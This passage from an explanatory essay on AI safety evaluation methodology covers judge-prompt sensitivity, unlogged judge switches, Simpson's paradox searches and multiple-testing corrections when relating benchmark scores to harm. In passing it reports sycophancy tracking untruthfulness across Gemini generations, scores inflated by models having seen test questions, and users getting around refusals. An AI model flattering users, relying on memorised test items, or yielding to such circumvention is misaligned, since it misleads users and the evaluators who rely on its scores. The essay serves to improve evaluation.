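| A candidate is more capable than every model in the sample | The comparison between models, with newer ones |
| Developers start to train or select for the score, or do so harder | The training runs or the best-of-n curve |
| The judge, its instructions or the format of the questions changes | The scoring of stored answers |
| The assistant gets new kinds of users or requests | The measurement of harm, in the new setting |
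| Most models score near the ceiling, or the questions become public | The whole check, with new or harder questions |

Rewording a judge's instructions can change an evaluation's results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored the same answers from six models with 12 different wordings of the judge's instructions. For requests about copyrighted material, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped.

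A company may not notice that its judge has changed. Keough's software was set to switch to a different judge if the main one reached its usage limit, and it did not record which judge scored each response. Keough found no sign of a switch in the scores but could not rule one out, and recommends logging the judge for every response.

The link can change between model generations even when the test stays the same. Across three generations of Gemini, Keough's correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50. The link grew stronger and did not reverse, but a company that measured it only in the first generation would have had the wrong figure by the third.

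*EvalSafetyGap* suggests combining a fixed set of questions with new, hidden ones. If scores rise only on the fixed set, the models have probably seen the questions. Some changes come without warning, such as when users learn to get around refusals, so the company should also have doctors review a small sample of conversations every month.

### Regimes that nobody thought of

The variable that matters may not be on the list, but the company can search for it if it has recorded enough about each model and conversation. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) automated such a search and applied it to data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The program fits a trend to all the data, splits the data into bands of another variable, and fits the trend again in each band. It scores each trend as 1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if not significant. If the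 average score across the bands has a different sign from the overall trend, it reports a Simpson's paradox. The search recovered a known paradox and found several new ones.

The method suits a site with 9.6 million questions much better than a sample of 40 models. Suppose the models are split into four bands of ten, and the true correlation in each band is +0.5. In almost a quarter of such samples, none of the bands would have a significant trend. If the overall trend was significant, the program would then falsely report a paradox. Because the program averages the signs, it would also miss a real reversal in one band if the other three agreed with the overall trend.

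With few models, reading the failures is probably more productive. The company can collect the conversations in which high-scoring models did harm, ask the doctors what those conversations have in common, and test the resulting idea on new data. Neither approach can find a regime that the company has never encountered, which is another reason to test beyond present use.

### Reversals that come from searching

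The opposite objection is that anyone who examines enough subgroups will find a reversal. Tanniou and colleagues report calculations for drug trials that find a significant overall benefit when the true benefit is the same for everyone. With six subgroups, at least one has an estimate in the harmful direction about 12% of the time, and with 15 subgroups, about 27%. Such chance reversals are much more common in small samples of models. If the true correlation between score and harm is −0.5 everywhere, at least one of six bands of eight models each will show a positive correlation about half the time.

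Requiring statistical significance removes most of these false alarms. In the same calculations, the chance of a significant harmful result in any of 15 subgroups was below 1%. But a significant result is weaker evidence when researchers can choose among many comparisons. The reversal for the discrimination benchmark DiscrimEval gives p ≈ 0.016 on Gail and Simon's test, but Eshuijs and colleagues' data allow 27 such tests for harm alone. Multiplying the p-value by 27, the simplest correction, gives 0.43.

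Tanniou and colleagues summarise the usual guidelines for drug trials, which are to choose a few subgroups in advance, have a strong reason for each, correct for the number of tests and report them all. A company can follow these rules for its main regimes and still search more widely, if it treats any finding from the search as a hypothesis and tests it on models not used in the search. It has too few models to set half aside, so it may have to wait for new releases to run those tests.

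If the score seems misleading for users who want approval for a decision, the company can have doctors review those conversations while it gathers more data. A false alarm would take up some of the doctors' time, but ignoring a real reversal could lead the company to choose the model that causes more injuries.
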